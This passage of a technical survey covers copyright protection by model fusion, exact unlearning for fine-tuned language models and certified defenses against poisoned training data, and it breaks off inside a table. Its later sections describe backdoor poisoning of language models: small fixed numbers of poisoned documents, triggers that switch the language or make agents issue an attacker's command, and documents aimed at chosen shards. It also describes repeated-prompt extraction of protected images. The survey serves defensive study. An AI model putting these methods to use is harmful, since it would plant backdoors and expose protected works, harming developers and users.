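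CP-Fuse made the matches 20 to 48 times shorter. On stories, they were close to the length expected by chance, shown in the last row, but on code and abstracts they were somewhat longer. Weighting the models equally at each token, which Vyas and colleagues had also proposed, left much longer matches, as the example with the memorized passage would suggest. The filter often avoided exact matches by inserting spaces or spelling mistakes, and a plagiarism detector still gave its code a score of 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.03 for CP-Fuse.

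CP-Fuse hardly changed the quality of the output. It solved 47% of the problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, compared with 42% to 43% for the individual models, and its stories got the same fluency score as theirs, about 2.2 out of 5. But the individual models had each memorized half the data, so this comparison doesn't show how much quality a developer would lose by using CP-Fuse instead of one well-trained model.

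The method also helped with less extreme memorization. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), an earlier version of the work, tested it on Llama models trained for only two passes over the data. Their matches fell from between 207 and 280 characters to 52 or 53, compared with about 45 by chance.

### One licensed model instead of two shards

CP-Fuse works only if no protected work reaches both shards. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by pairing a safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, with a "risky" model trained on anything. At each token, the system moves as far from the safe model toward the risky one as a budget allows, and saves unused budget for later tokens.

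In one test, running a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters together with Llama 3.1 70B took 1.1 times as long as running Llama alone. Across six pairs of models, the method removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the risky and safe models.

Vijayavallabh shows that the guarantee can become meaningless because the budget grows with the length of the answer. At one of He and colleagues' settings, a 200-token answer has a budget of about 866 bits. The protected 50-token passages in the test had a median surprisal of about 231 bits, and the budget would allow the system to reproduce any of the 758 passages with certainty. Even a budget of 144 bits limits the chance of copying the median passage only to 63%, because it restricts the average divergence from the safe model, not the maximum.

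An empty guarantee doesn't mean that copying will occur, but in tests on nine pairs of models, long near-exact copies did begin to appear near the threshold, when the budget per token reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the work's surprisal per token.

Vijayavallabh proposes drawing several complete answers from the safe model and choosing the best. With 64 drafts, any text is at most 64 times as likely to appear as in a single draft, a limit of six bits regardless of the answer's length. The method took 21.8 times as much computation as Anchored Decoding on the same server, and its answers can't be better than the safe model's best drafts. It also can't replace the two-shard rule, because neither shard model is safe for every work.

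### Works that reach both shards

A popular book may appear in full on several websites, and reviews, essays and forum posts may quote its best-known pages. If five documents contain the same passage and each goes to one of two shards at random, there is a 94% chance that both shards receive it.

This problem does not show up in the bound. Suppose both models have memorized the same passage and reproduce it half the time, and otherwise behave identically. The distance between them is zero, so $k$ is zero, which looks like perfect protection, but the combined model also reproduces the passage half the time. Two models can agree because they learned the same general pattern or because they memorized the same text, and the minimum rule treats both cases alike.

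Vyas and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to use $m + 1$ shards when a work appears in at most $m$ records, which guarantees that at least one model never saw it. The system can then take the minimum over all the models. A passage in 20 documents would need 21 shards, and each additional model can only reduce their overlap and raise $k$. The second remedy is to group records by content or author before splitting them. Vyas and colleagues expect approximate grouping to be enough for most works.

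Copyright makes the grouping harder than ordinary removal of duplicates. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, from which Andy Warhol made 16 portraits. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph could still reproduce Goldsmith's protected expression. To build a model that is truly safe for the photograph, developers would have to remove the portraits too, but text or image matching might not connect them to the photograph.

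### Repeated prompts and a model that is certain

A small chance of copying can become large if someone tries often enough. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2026) discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator protected by a version of CP-k. The attacker repeats a prompt and keeps the output most similar to a target image. With the target's original caption as the prompt, this raised the chance of getting an infringing image from 0.40% to 13.64%. With prompts optimized for the attack, the chance rose from 8.52% to 77.36%.

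Repetition wouldn't matter if the chance per attempt were really as small as $2^{-190}$. Cohen therefore finds the 0.40% more significant than the amplification, since a short caption contains nothing that copyright protects. CP-k uses a fixed threshold, whereas the tested system released a fixed share of the outputs, so the original theorem doesn't apply to it directly. To recognize the best match, the attacker also needs a copy of the target, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

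Cohen's own counterexample needs only one prompt. Imagine a training method that produces an ordinary language model plus a lookup table. If a prompt describes the ideas of a work in the training data, the model returns that work word for word. Otherwise it answers normally. Now apply the two-shard rule:

1. A user asks for advice in rhyme about making one's way through life, which describes Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* without quoting it.
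2. The first model has the book in its table and returns it with probability 1, so every other text has a probability of zero.
3. The second model never saw the book and gives it some tiny probability $s$.
4. The minimum is $s$ for the book and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the combined model returns the book with certainty.

The theorem still holds, because on this prompt $k$ equals $\log_2(1/s)$, the book's entire surprisal. The two-shard rule gives only a $k$ that depends on the prompt, and here $k$ is too large to protect anything. CP-k would set a threshold in advance, but on some prompts it might reject every output and never finish.

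Cohen also shows that a small $k$ on every prompt isn't enough to protect the training data. In one example, the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, and the deployed model answers prompt number $j$ with a slightly biased one, where the bias depends on the $j$th bit of the training data. With $k = 0.1$, the correct bit comes up about 53.6% of the time. A user can recover the entire training set by repeating each prompt and taking the majority answer.

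Nobody would deliberately build such models, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in practice, but the counterexamples show that the definition alone can't guarantee protection. A real model may also behave like the lookup table on some prompts, if it has memorized a famous text and assigns it a probability close to 1.

### The clean-room alternative

Cohen proposes judging the user and the model together. The idea comes from clean-room design, in which engineers who have not seen a product build a compatible one from a description of what it does. In the clean room for a given protected work, the same user works with a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. A user is $\beta$-blameless if, in every clean room, their chance of producing something too similar to the excluded work, or to any other work the model had no access to, is at most $\beta$.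 A training method is $(\kappa, \beta)$-clean if every $\beta$-blameless user has a probability of at most $\kappa$ of copying any protected work when using the real model.

The definition covers everything the user does, including sending many prompts and editing the answers. Under mild assumptions, it also excludes models that, like the lookup table, let someone who knows only a work's ideas obtain its exact wording.

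Cohen proves that training with differential privacy meets the definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one record derives from any protected work. If the data give access to $N$ protected works, the guarantee holds for

$$\kappa \ge (e^{\varepsilon} N + 1)\beta + N\delta$$

The proof applies differential privacy to each work separately and adds up the risks. With $\varepsilon = 5$, $N = 200{,}000$ and a negligible $\delta$, a person writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk needs a $\beta$ of about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. A novelist who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk needs about $3 \times 10^{-17}$. (The paper gives $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-15}$, which don't follow from its formula.) Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$, so the toast writer could barely meet the requirement, and the novelist, who could not, would do better to write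 without the model.

Cohen considers it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough for pretraining, but thinks building one with tens of thousands of records for fine-tuning would be feasible, though expensive. Because nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless, Cohen suggests a simpler rule for deciding who pays when copying occurs. The provider would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could determine by examining it.

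### What a formal test misses

Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that tests of this kind, including differential privacy, are both too lenient and too strict to settle whether an output infringes copyright. They are too lenient because protected expression can arrive through copies and derivatives, as in the Warhol example. They are also too strict, because copyright law lets anyone reuse facts, ideas, methods and text whose copyright has expired. Even using protected expression may be fair use, as the US Supreme Court recognized in a case about 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman".

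The two-shard rule can't make these distinctions. Like a majority vote, it suppresses anything that appears in only one shard, so a fact that only one article reports is lost along with the article's wording.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues considered a more permissive version, in which the safe model for a song could be trained on the song and produce lawful parodies of it. But the deployed model must also stay close to the safe models for all other works. If those models were not trained on the song, they would give the parody a very low probability, and the deployed model would have to do the same.

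Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, point out that someone who copied a work has no legal defense in showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that a comparison with a safe model wouldn't excuse an output that is substantially similar to a work in the training data, and thinks any protection the method offers comes from making such outputs unlikely. On that view, a test can still be useful if it blocks some lawful text, but it fails if it lets protected text through.

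## 2024 to 2026: deleting data from fine-tuned language models

Limits on copying control what a model outputs, but the protected text still influences the model's weights. People who want their text removed altogether need exact unlearning, which SISA achieves by retraining only the shard model that used the text. Training a whole language model on each shard takes a lot of compute, so most work since 2024 has split only the fine-tuning data and trained an adapter on each shard, on top of one frozen base model.

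### What the guarantee covers

Adapters take up much less storage than full models. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) used adapters of 38 megabytes for a model with 700 million parameters. SISA's layout of 20 shards and 50 slices needs 1,000 checkpoints, which would take 38 gigabytes as adapters and about 2.7 terabytes as full models.

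The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on patients' letters, and Jane Smith asks it to delete hers. Retraining one adapter removes the letter's influence from everything the clinic trained. But if a web page about her illness was in the pretraining data, the base model may still reproduce it. Removing that page's influence would mean pretraining the base model again and then retraining every adapter, because each adapter was trained to work with the old base model. FlexOlmo's removable experts have the same limit.

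TOFU, a common benchmark, doesn't reveal this problem. Its 4,000 questions and answers are about invented authors, so the base model can't have learned about them in pretraining, whereas it may have already learned about real people and books.

### Switching off layers instead of retraining

Even a short retraining run can interrupt a service. S3T (Sequence-aware Sharded Sliced Training) avoids retraining after most deletions. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. Like SISA, it divides each shard into slices, but it trains a different layer's adapter at each stage:

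1. It trains the adapter in the model's last layer on the first slice, with the adapters in all other layers switched off.
2. It freezes that adapter and trains the one in the layer before it on the first two slices.
3. It continues toward the input, adding one slice and one layer (or group of layers) at a time.

The adapter from stage three has trained only on slices one to three. If someone deletes a record from slice three, the provider switches off that adapter and all later ones. The adapters from stages one and two keep working because they never trained on the record. One set of adapters replaces all the checkpoints that SISA would store for the shard.

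A deletion from the first slice a copy was trained on would disable the whole copy, so S3T trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders are 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the provider uses the last copy, which still has three clean slices. If three random deletions hit this shard, there is a 44% chance that some copy still starts with at least two clean slices, compared with 12.5% for a single copy.

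Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measure capacity by the expected number of random deletions before the system has no usable model left. With $m$ shards, $L$ slices per shard and $B$ copies (up to $L$), it is about

$$mL\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{mB}\right)$$

For five shards and 32 slices, this gives 365 deletions with one copy and 685 with eight. In an experiment with these settings, eight copies handled 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA. Adding copies beyond $L$ doesn't increase the number of deletions, because only $L$ different slices can come first.

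This comparison assumes that SISA, like S3T, avoids retraining and falls back on its last clean checkpoint, although SISA was designed to retrain. On small images with five shards and four slices, SISA ran out of usable models after about 40 deletions, while S3T lasted longer and stayed more accurate. Over 1,000 deletions, deletion took 2.8 times as long with SISA as with S3T, and 25 times as long when everything was retrained after each request.

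S3T also meets a weaker standard than the definition of exact unlearning that Bourtoule and colleagues gave for SISA. After a deletion, no adapter in use has trained on the deleted record, but the system has also stopped using other people's records from the same slice and possibly later ones. Training without the deleted record would have kept those records, so S3T meets the SISA definition again only after the provider retrains.

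Training one layer at a time reduces accuracy very little. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models to follow instructions and tested them on eight benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.8 with S3T's training and 61.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, and the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 63.5 and 63.4. But the models already averaged 58.7 and 61.4 before fine-tuning, so there was little improvement to lose. The deletion tests used only image classifiers, so they don't show how quickly a language model gets worse as its layers are switched off.

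### Merging adapters into one model

S3T still runs one model per shard for every query. Adapter Partition and Aggregation (APA) merges the adapters so that the provider needs to run only one model. *Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents APA as a method for recommendation. Its model takes the titles a user liked and disliked and predicts whether the user will like another.

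APA split 1,024 training examples into four shards by meaning and trained an adapter on each. For every query, it finds similar examples in a separate validation set and checks how well each adapter handles them. It then averages the adapters' weights, favoring the adapters with the smallest errors, and runs the merged model once.

The table shows how often each method ranks a title the user liked above one the user disliked, where 0.5 is guessing.

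| Method | Books | Films |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter trained on all the data | 0.674 | 0.743 |
| SISA with four shards | 0.673 | 0.704 |
| APA with four shards | 0.683 | 0.726 |

Retraining one adapter was 3.96 times faster than retraining on all the data, and merging added only about 0.02 seconds per query. Accuracy held up with 256 examples per shard but dropped clearly with 128.

It is doubtful that APA's deletions are exact. Its grouping depends on the whole training set, so one deletion could move other examples to different shards. APA also caps the size of each shard, so removing one example can make room for another. Kuo and colleagues point out that such changes may require rerunning the whole procedure, whereas Hu and colleagues retrain only the affected adapter. Splitting at random would avoid the problem, but on books it lowered APA's score to 0.650, below SISA's.

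Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, gives each person or document a separate shard. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on each shard and averages the resulting weight changes. To delete someone's data, the provider repeats that person's short training run and subtracts its result from the merged model. The provider must therefore still have the data when the request arrives, and the repeated run must produce exactly the same weights as before.

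Plain averaging fails when it combines many people's models. On TOFU, averaging 200 models produced one no better than the model before fine-tuning. SIFT-Masks therefore chooses a random direction, up or down, for each weight before training, and each person's training may move the weight only in that direction. It also stores a mask for each person that records which weights their training changed, and applies that mask to the merged model when answering their queries. The directions don't depend on anyone's data, so deleting one person leaves everyone else's mask unchanged.

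On comments from 2,500 Reddit users, SIFT-Masks identified which forum a comment came from with 82% accuracy. One adapter trained on everyone's comments reached 74%, and merging without masks reached 59%. SIFT-Masks needed 3 gigabytes of storage, compared with 95 for keeping every adapter separately. The method suits services that already know who is asking, because someone without a mask gets the plain merged model, which is much less accurate.

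### How many queries arrive between deletions

With more shards, each deletion takes less computation but each query takes more. In *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024) compared sharded fine-tuning with in-context learning, which puts a few training examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

Deleting an example from a prompt takes almost no computation, but exact unlearning also requires that the provider would have chosen the remaining examples without the deleted record. Random selection makes this easy, since the provider can draw a replacement. Choosing typical examples from groups of similar records usually works better, but one deletion can change the groups. Muresanu and colleagues' method, ERASE, rounds the center of each group to a coarse grid, so most deletions change nothing.

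If each deletion takes $U$ arithmetic operations, each query takes $I$, and $q$ queries arrive per deletion, the total per deletion is $U + qI$. The table gives measured totals, in trillions of operations, for the task of judging whether sentences about sports are plausible.

| Method | One deletion | With 1,000 queries | With 2,500 queries | With 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 71 | 78 | 89 | 141 |
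| Four shards | 14 | 42 | 84 | 293 |
| Two examples in the prompt | about 0 | 21 | 52 | 207 |
| Four examples in the prompt | about 0 | 35 | 86 | 345 |

Putting two examples in the prompt takes less compute than using four shards, regardless of the number of queries. Above about 5,200 queries per deletion, retraining one ordinary model takes the least compute. If the task needs four examples, sharding takes the least compute only between about 2,100 and 2,700 queries per deletion.

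A busy service would usually be far above that range. With a million queries a day, it would need more than 190 deletions a day before putting two examples in the prompt used less compute than retraining a single model after each deletion. Handling deletions in batches would favor the single model further.

If four merged adapters took the same amount of computation to run as one model, the total at 10,000 queries would be 84 trillion operations, less than any option in the table. Nobody has shown that merging would preserve accuracy on this task.

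The size of the fine-tuning set also matters. Muresanu and colleagues used small tasks, some with only a few hundred examples. If the training set were 100 times larger, each deletion would take about 100 times as much compute, and four shards would still use less compute overall than one model up to about 270,000 queries per deletion. Changing a two-example prompt would still take almost no compute, but the prompt couldn't use the extra data. ERASE was about as accurate as sharded fine-tuning on several of the 15 tasks tested but not on others, and Muresanu and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

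### Replaying the training run

Deterministic replay, sharding's main exact rival, trains one ordinary model and keeps a record of how the training went. Abdullah X (2025) describes it in *Unlearning at Scale*:

1. During training, the system logs which records went into each small batch, along with the random seed, the learning rate and the position of each weight update. It also saves occasional checkpoints.
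2. When a deletion request arrives, it loads the latest checkpoint from before the model first saw the record.
3. It repeats the rest of the run with the same settings, but puts a blank example that has no effect on the weights in the deleted record's place.

The result should match, bit for bit, a run in which that place was always blank. Abdullah X tested this on models of 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Every weight matched a separate comparison run, and so did the optimizer's internal state, which affects later training. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug there could have affected both in the same way.

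Ordinary retraining produced different weights because it fills the gap left by the deleted record, which changes the contents of one batch and shifts everything that follows. Both sets of weights exclude the record, so a provider has to state which one it promises.

Replay saves little computation unless the record came late in training. If $r$ deleted records are scattered at random through a single pass over a large dataset, the expected share of the run to repeat is about

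$$\frac{r}{r+1}$$

With a single pass over the data, deleting one record means repeating half the training run on average, and deleting 20 means repeating 95%. With five passes, every record already appears in the first, so deleting just one means repeating about 90% of the run on average. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, deleting a random 5% of the records took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

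The table compares replay with 20 sharded adapters, assuming one training pass and no slices.

| | 20 sharded adapters | Deterministic replay |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 20 adapters | Checkpoints and a small log |
| Training repeated for one deletion | 5% | About 50% |
| Training repeated for 20 deletions at once | 64% | About 95% |
| Accuracy | Lower if the shards are too small | Same as ordinary training |
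| Model runs per query | 20, or one if merged | One |

In these tests, the log was at most 0.2% of the size of one checkpoint. Each checkpoint of the 2.8-billion-parameter model needs about 11 gigabytes, though fine-tuning only an adapter would make the checkpoints smaller.

Both methods require users to trust the provider. With sharding, they must trust that records never crossed between shards and that the provider retrained the right adapter. With replay, they must trust the log. An auditor who has the log, the remaining data and the checkpoint could repeat the run and compare the weights, which is a stronger check than looking at a finished model. But Abdullah X warns that an operator who controls the files and their recorded fingerprints could replace both. The log also keeps the deleted record's identifier, which may itself be personal information.

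Replay also depends on keeping the same software and hardware. All the tests used a single graphics processor, but large training runs use many, and the order in which they combine results can change the final bits. A provider also cannot use replay on a model it trained without a log.

A provider could also combine the two methods by logging each shard's training and replaying only the affected part. Muresanu and colleagues assume something similar when they estimate that a deletion requires, on average, repeating half of one shard's training.

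### Is SISA impractical for large models?

Surveys often dismiss SISA for language models. In *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024) call it "not very practical for LLMs" because of the storage and computation needed to keep checkpoints, retrain and answer queries. They add that more shards make the ensemble less useful. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) repeat these objections in *DP2Unlearning* and criticize APA for high memory use and poor scaling to large datasets.

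The objection that sharding takes too much storage holds for whole models but is weak for adapters, since 1,000 adapter checkpoints can fit in 38 gigabytes. Sharding also makes retraining faster when deletion requests are occasional, and APA achieved a nearly fourfold speed-up with four shards. This speed-up disappears with large batches of deletions. *Customized Retrieval-Augmented Generation with LLM for Debiasing Recommendation Unlearning* (2025) notes that 100 random deletions across ten shards will almost certainly affect every shard.

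The evidence on weak shard models is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, SISA lost almost nothing on books but about 0.04 on films. These tests used only about a thousand training examples, so they provide little evidence about large fine-tuning sets, where each shard would have more data but the task might also be harder.

The strongest objection to sharding is the extra computation needed to answer queries. Muresanu and colleagues measured four times as much arithmetic per query with four shards, and no choice of adapter avoids this while the system combines separate outputs. Merging the models into one avoids it but loses the poisoning certificates.

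SISA is therefore practical for fine-tuning when deletions are frequent compared with queries, or when merging the models works well enough. The surveys' judgment is more convincing for pretraining, because each shard needs a full model and enough text to train it.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning avoids most of this cost by adjusting the finished model. One common method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. Other methods also train on data the provider wants to keep, to preserve more of the model's general ability. All of these methods target the model's behavior, so a model can stop producing a text on the tested prompts while the text still influences its weights. Abdullah X cites work from 2025 in which apparently forgotten behavior could sometimes be restored quickly.

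*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) compared several approximate methods with exact retraining on TOFU, using the language model Phi-1.5. The table shows how closely the model's output matched the deleted text and how well the model performed in general.

| Method | Match with deleted text | General performance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 0.437 | 0.567 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.240 |
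| Gradient ascent plus training on retained data | 0.437 | 0.516 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.272 | 0.282 |

A model that never trained on the text scores 0.437, because different answers to the same question share many words. Gradient ascent pushed the score far below that and more than halved general performance. When training on retained data was added, the score was the same as for exact retraining, but general performance was lower, so the two models were not equivalent. Matching a retrained model on one test can't show that a record has no remaining influence.

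Comparing the language models from before and after deletion can expose the deleted text, as it did with classifiers. One measure of successful extraction rose from 0.070 with the old model alone to 0.120 when the attack compared it with an exactly retrained model. The same attack reached only 0.073 to 0.090 against the approximate methods, partly because some of them had damaged the new model so badly that the comparison revealed less.

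## 2025 to 2026: poisoned language models and certificates for generated text

A deletion request identifies the record to remove, but a provider usually doesn't know which records are poisoned, or whether any are. The certificates for classifiers work without this knowledge, as long as the attacker altered only a few records. Whether they can protect language models depends on how many documents an attacker needs to poison, and on whether the proofs extend from a single label to a whole text.

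### A fixed number of documents

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million tokens of poison, which few attackers could place. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

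Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. After training, the researchers had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

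A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gave the same result. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behavior.

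Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared, and increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the language-switch attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded more than 80% of the time at all three dataset sizes tested.

The learning rate mattered much more. When the researchers lowered GPT-3.5's learning rate to a sixteenth of the highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate rose from 20 to 90. Later training on clean data also weakened the backdoors. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5 models on 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia.

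### What a fixed dose means for shards

Souly and colleagues didn't test sharded models, so the consequences for sharding can only be inferred. By the usual vote count, a certificate against 250 documents needs a margin of 501 votes, which requires at least 501 shards even if they all agree. With a margin of 36% of the votes, as in the running example, it would require 1,392 shards. Models trained on shards that small would be of little use.

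In practice, a few shards might be enough. If it takes roughly the same number of documents to poison every model, an attacker has to place that many in each shard. Spreading 250 documents over three shards puts about 83 in each, fewer than the 100 that failed. The table assumes that 250 documents are enough to poison any shard model and that fewer are not. The real threshold is between 100 and 250, so the attacker might need fewer documents than the last two columns show.

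| Shards | Documents per shard if 250 are scattered | Documents needed to put 250 in every shard | Documents needed to put 250 in a bare majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 3 | 83 | 750 | 500 |
| 10 | 25 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| 50 | 5 | 12,500 | 6,500 |

A curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results suggests the same for fine-tuning. With $\beta$ poisoned examples among $n$, it gives a success rate of

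$$0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

To succeed 50% of the time, the attacker needs about 19 poisoned examples if the model trains on 20,000 examples, and about 17 if it trains on 1,000. Splitting 20,000 examples into 20 shards therefore hardly changes the number needed per model, but it raises the total from 19 to about 340 for all 20 models. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so these numbers are rough.

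Placing more poisoned documents takes an attacker more effort. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a poisoned comment on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting. Getting 250 documents into each of 50 shards would take nearly 10 million pages.

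An attacker who knows the hash that assigns records can aim documents at particular shards, as with images. With 50 shards, a computer can easily try the 50 or so small changes of wording it takes to put a document in the chosen shard. The attacker then needs to poison only a bare majority of the shards, or even fewer on a divided question. In the running example, moving ten votes from A to B would change the answer, so 2,500 aimed documents could be enough. A secret key in the hash, like the one Wang and Feizi suggested for images, would prevent the attacker from choosing shards, but they could still scatter documents across them.

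How well voting works also depends on the type of backdoor. Models that produce random tokens are unlikely to choose the same ones. If 40 of 50 shard models wrote gibberish and the other ten agreed on a sensible next word, that word would probably win with ten votes. A backdoor that made models switch to German or issue a fixed command would be more dangerous, because the poisoned models would vote together.

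Sharding offers no such benefit against poison that only lowers quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text follows an approximate power law in the share of poisoned data. A random split gives every shard that same share.

### Smaller models and harder behavior

The fixed-dose argument assumes that shard models respond to poison like the models in the study, which had at least 600 million parameters. If developers split the data for a 13-billion-parameter model and shrink the shard models in proportion, they stay above that size only up to about 21 shards. Nobody has measured the dose needed to poison the much smaller models that hundreds of shards would require.

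There is some evidence that small models are harder to poison, at least with complicated behavior. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor had to survive this later training and make the agent issue the attacker's command. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 13% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion.

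With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded at any of the three sizes, though the researchers trained only one model per setting. With 50,000 documents and a rarer trigger, it succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model and 20.8% for the middle one. The figure of 250 therefore applies to simple behavior measured right after pretraining, and is not the amount needed to poison language models in general. If the trend continues at smaller sizes, a small shard model might need more poison than a large one. It might also be too weak to do the task.

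### Stability and validity

None of this is a guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker extended the vote-counting proofs to generated text with a method called Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA). They distinguish two properties a developer might want to prove: stability, meaning that an attacker cannot change the output at all, and validity, meaning that an attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output.

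For a classifier with few classes, proving that poisoning can't change the output is nearly the same as proving that it can't cause a particular harmful output. For text, the two differ greatly. In a chemical procedure, changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 may matter, so every token needs to be stable. In advice about cleaning a kitchen counter, the answer can start with "You" or "To", as long as it never recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. A developer can rule out that recommendation without proving that every word would stay the same.

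The ordinary certificate also fails for generated text. Suppose the shard models have written "Add 2.3" and vote 48 to 2 for "grams" as the next word. The margin certifies that word against many changes to the training data, but only if the text before it stays the same. If poisoning changes "Add" to "Pipette", the models are continuing a different text, and how they would vote is unknown.

For stability, the radius of a generated text is the smallest radius among its tokens so far. If the first three tokens have radii of 12, 9 and 15, an attack with nine alterations can't change the first token. The second vote therefore starts from the same text, and the attack can't change its result either. The same holds for the third. The three tokens together have a radius of 9, and one close vote limits the guarantee for all the text after it.

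For validity, the developer first lists the harmful phrases. The system then checks each token of a phrase with the earlier ones already in place, as if the attack had succeeded up to that point. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest radius, which is cautious because blocking any one token would be enough to prevent the exact phrase. The certificate covers only the listed wording in the position tested, so ruling out "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "combine ammonia and bleach".

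### Moving votes to one token

Under the usual assumption, each altered record gives the attacker control of one shard's vote. The attacker can make a chosen token win with the fewest changed votes by moving one vote at a time to it from whichever rival is ahead.

Suppose 50 models cast 22 votes for A, 20 for B and 8 for C, and C is the harmful token:

1. Two votes move from A to C. The count is now 20, 20 and 10.
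2. A and B are level, so the attacker has to take votes from both in turn. After six more moves, the count is 17, 17 and 16.
3. One more vote from B gives 17, 16 and 17, a tie between A and C.
4. A tenth vote, from A, gives 16, 16 and 18, and C wins.

If ties go to A, the harmful token, C, cannot win with nine alterations. Comparing C with A alone would wrongly suggest that eight are enough, but after eight votes move from A to C, A has 14, B has 20 and C has 16, so B wins. Two alterations are enough to change the output from A to B, so an output can be hard to turn into the harmful token even when it is easy to change.

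In general, if token $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the attacker needs the smallest number $r$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{c \neq t} \max\{0,\; n_c - (n_t + r - 1)\} \le r$$

where $t$ is the target. The left side counts the votes that its rivals must lose to end up behind it. In the example it is 10 for $r = 9$, which is too many, and 8 for $r = 10$.

### Phrases and conversations

Voting on every token is slow because all the shard models must finish one vote before any can start on the next token. Ghitu and Wicker also let each model generate several tokens on its own before a vote on the whole phrase. The proof is the same, with phrases in place of tokens. But phrases that differ by a single word count as different votes, so the votes are split among more phrases as the phrases get longer.

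Checking for harmful answers with five-token phrases took a fifth as many model runs as with single tokens and gave similar guarantees. Later phrases were often easier to certify than earlier ones, partly because the models tended to settle into the same stock refusal. Part of the measured robustness therefore comes from answers with little content.

The third kind of certificate covers several answers at once, using the idea behind collective certificates for classifiers. For example, an attacker who wants the model to give a harmful answer and confirm it when asked "Are you sure?" must win both votes with the same poisoned records. The calculation treats the prompts as fixed, whereas in a real conversation a changed first answer becomes part of the next prompt. The experiments used batches of 100 test prompts, so they don't show how well the guarantee would hold in a long conversation.

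### 500 models that call tools

In the largest test, the system had to choose the right outside tool for a user's request. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and trained one adapter per shard on a 1-billion-parameter model. They counted any valid tool call other than the correct one as harmful.

| | Adapters in all layers | Adapters in the last three layers | No fine-tuning |
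|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool | 67% | 54% | 40% |
| Median certified radius | 249 | 163 | none |
| Time per answer on one GPU | 150 seconds | about 25 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

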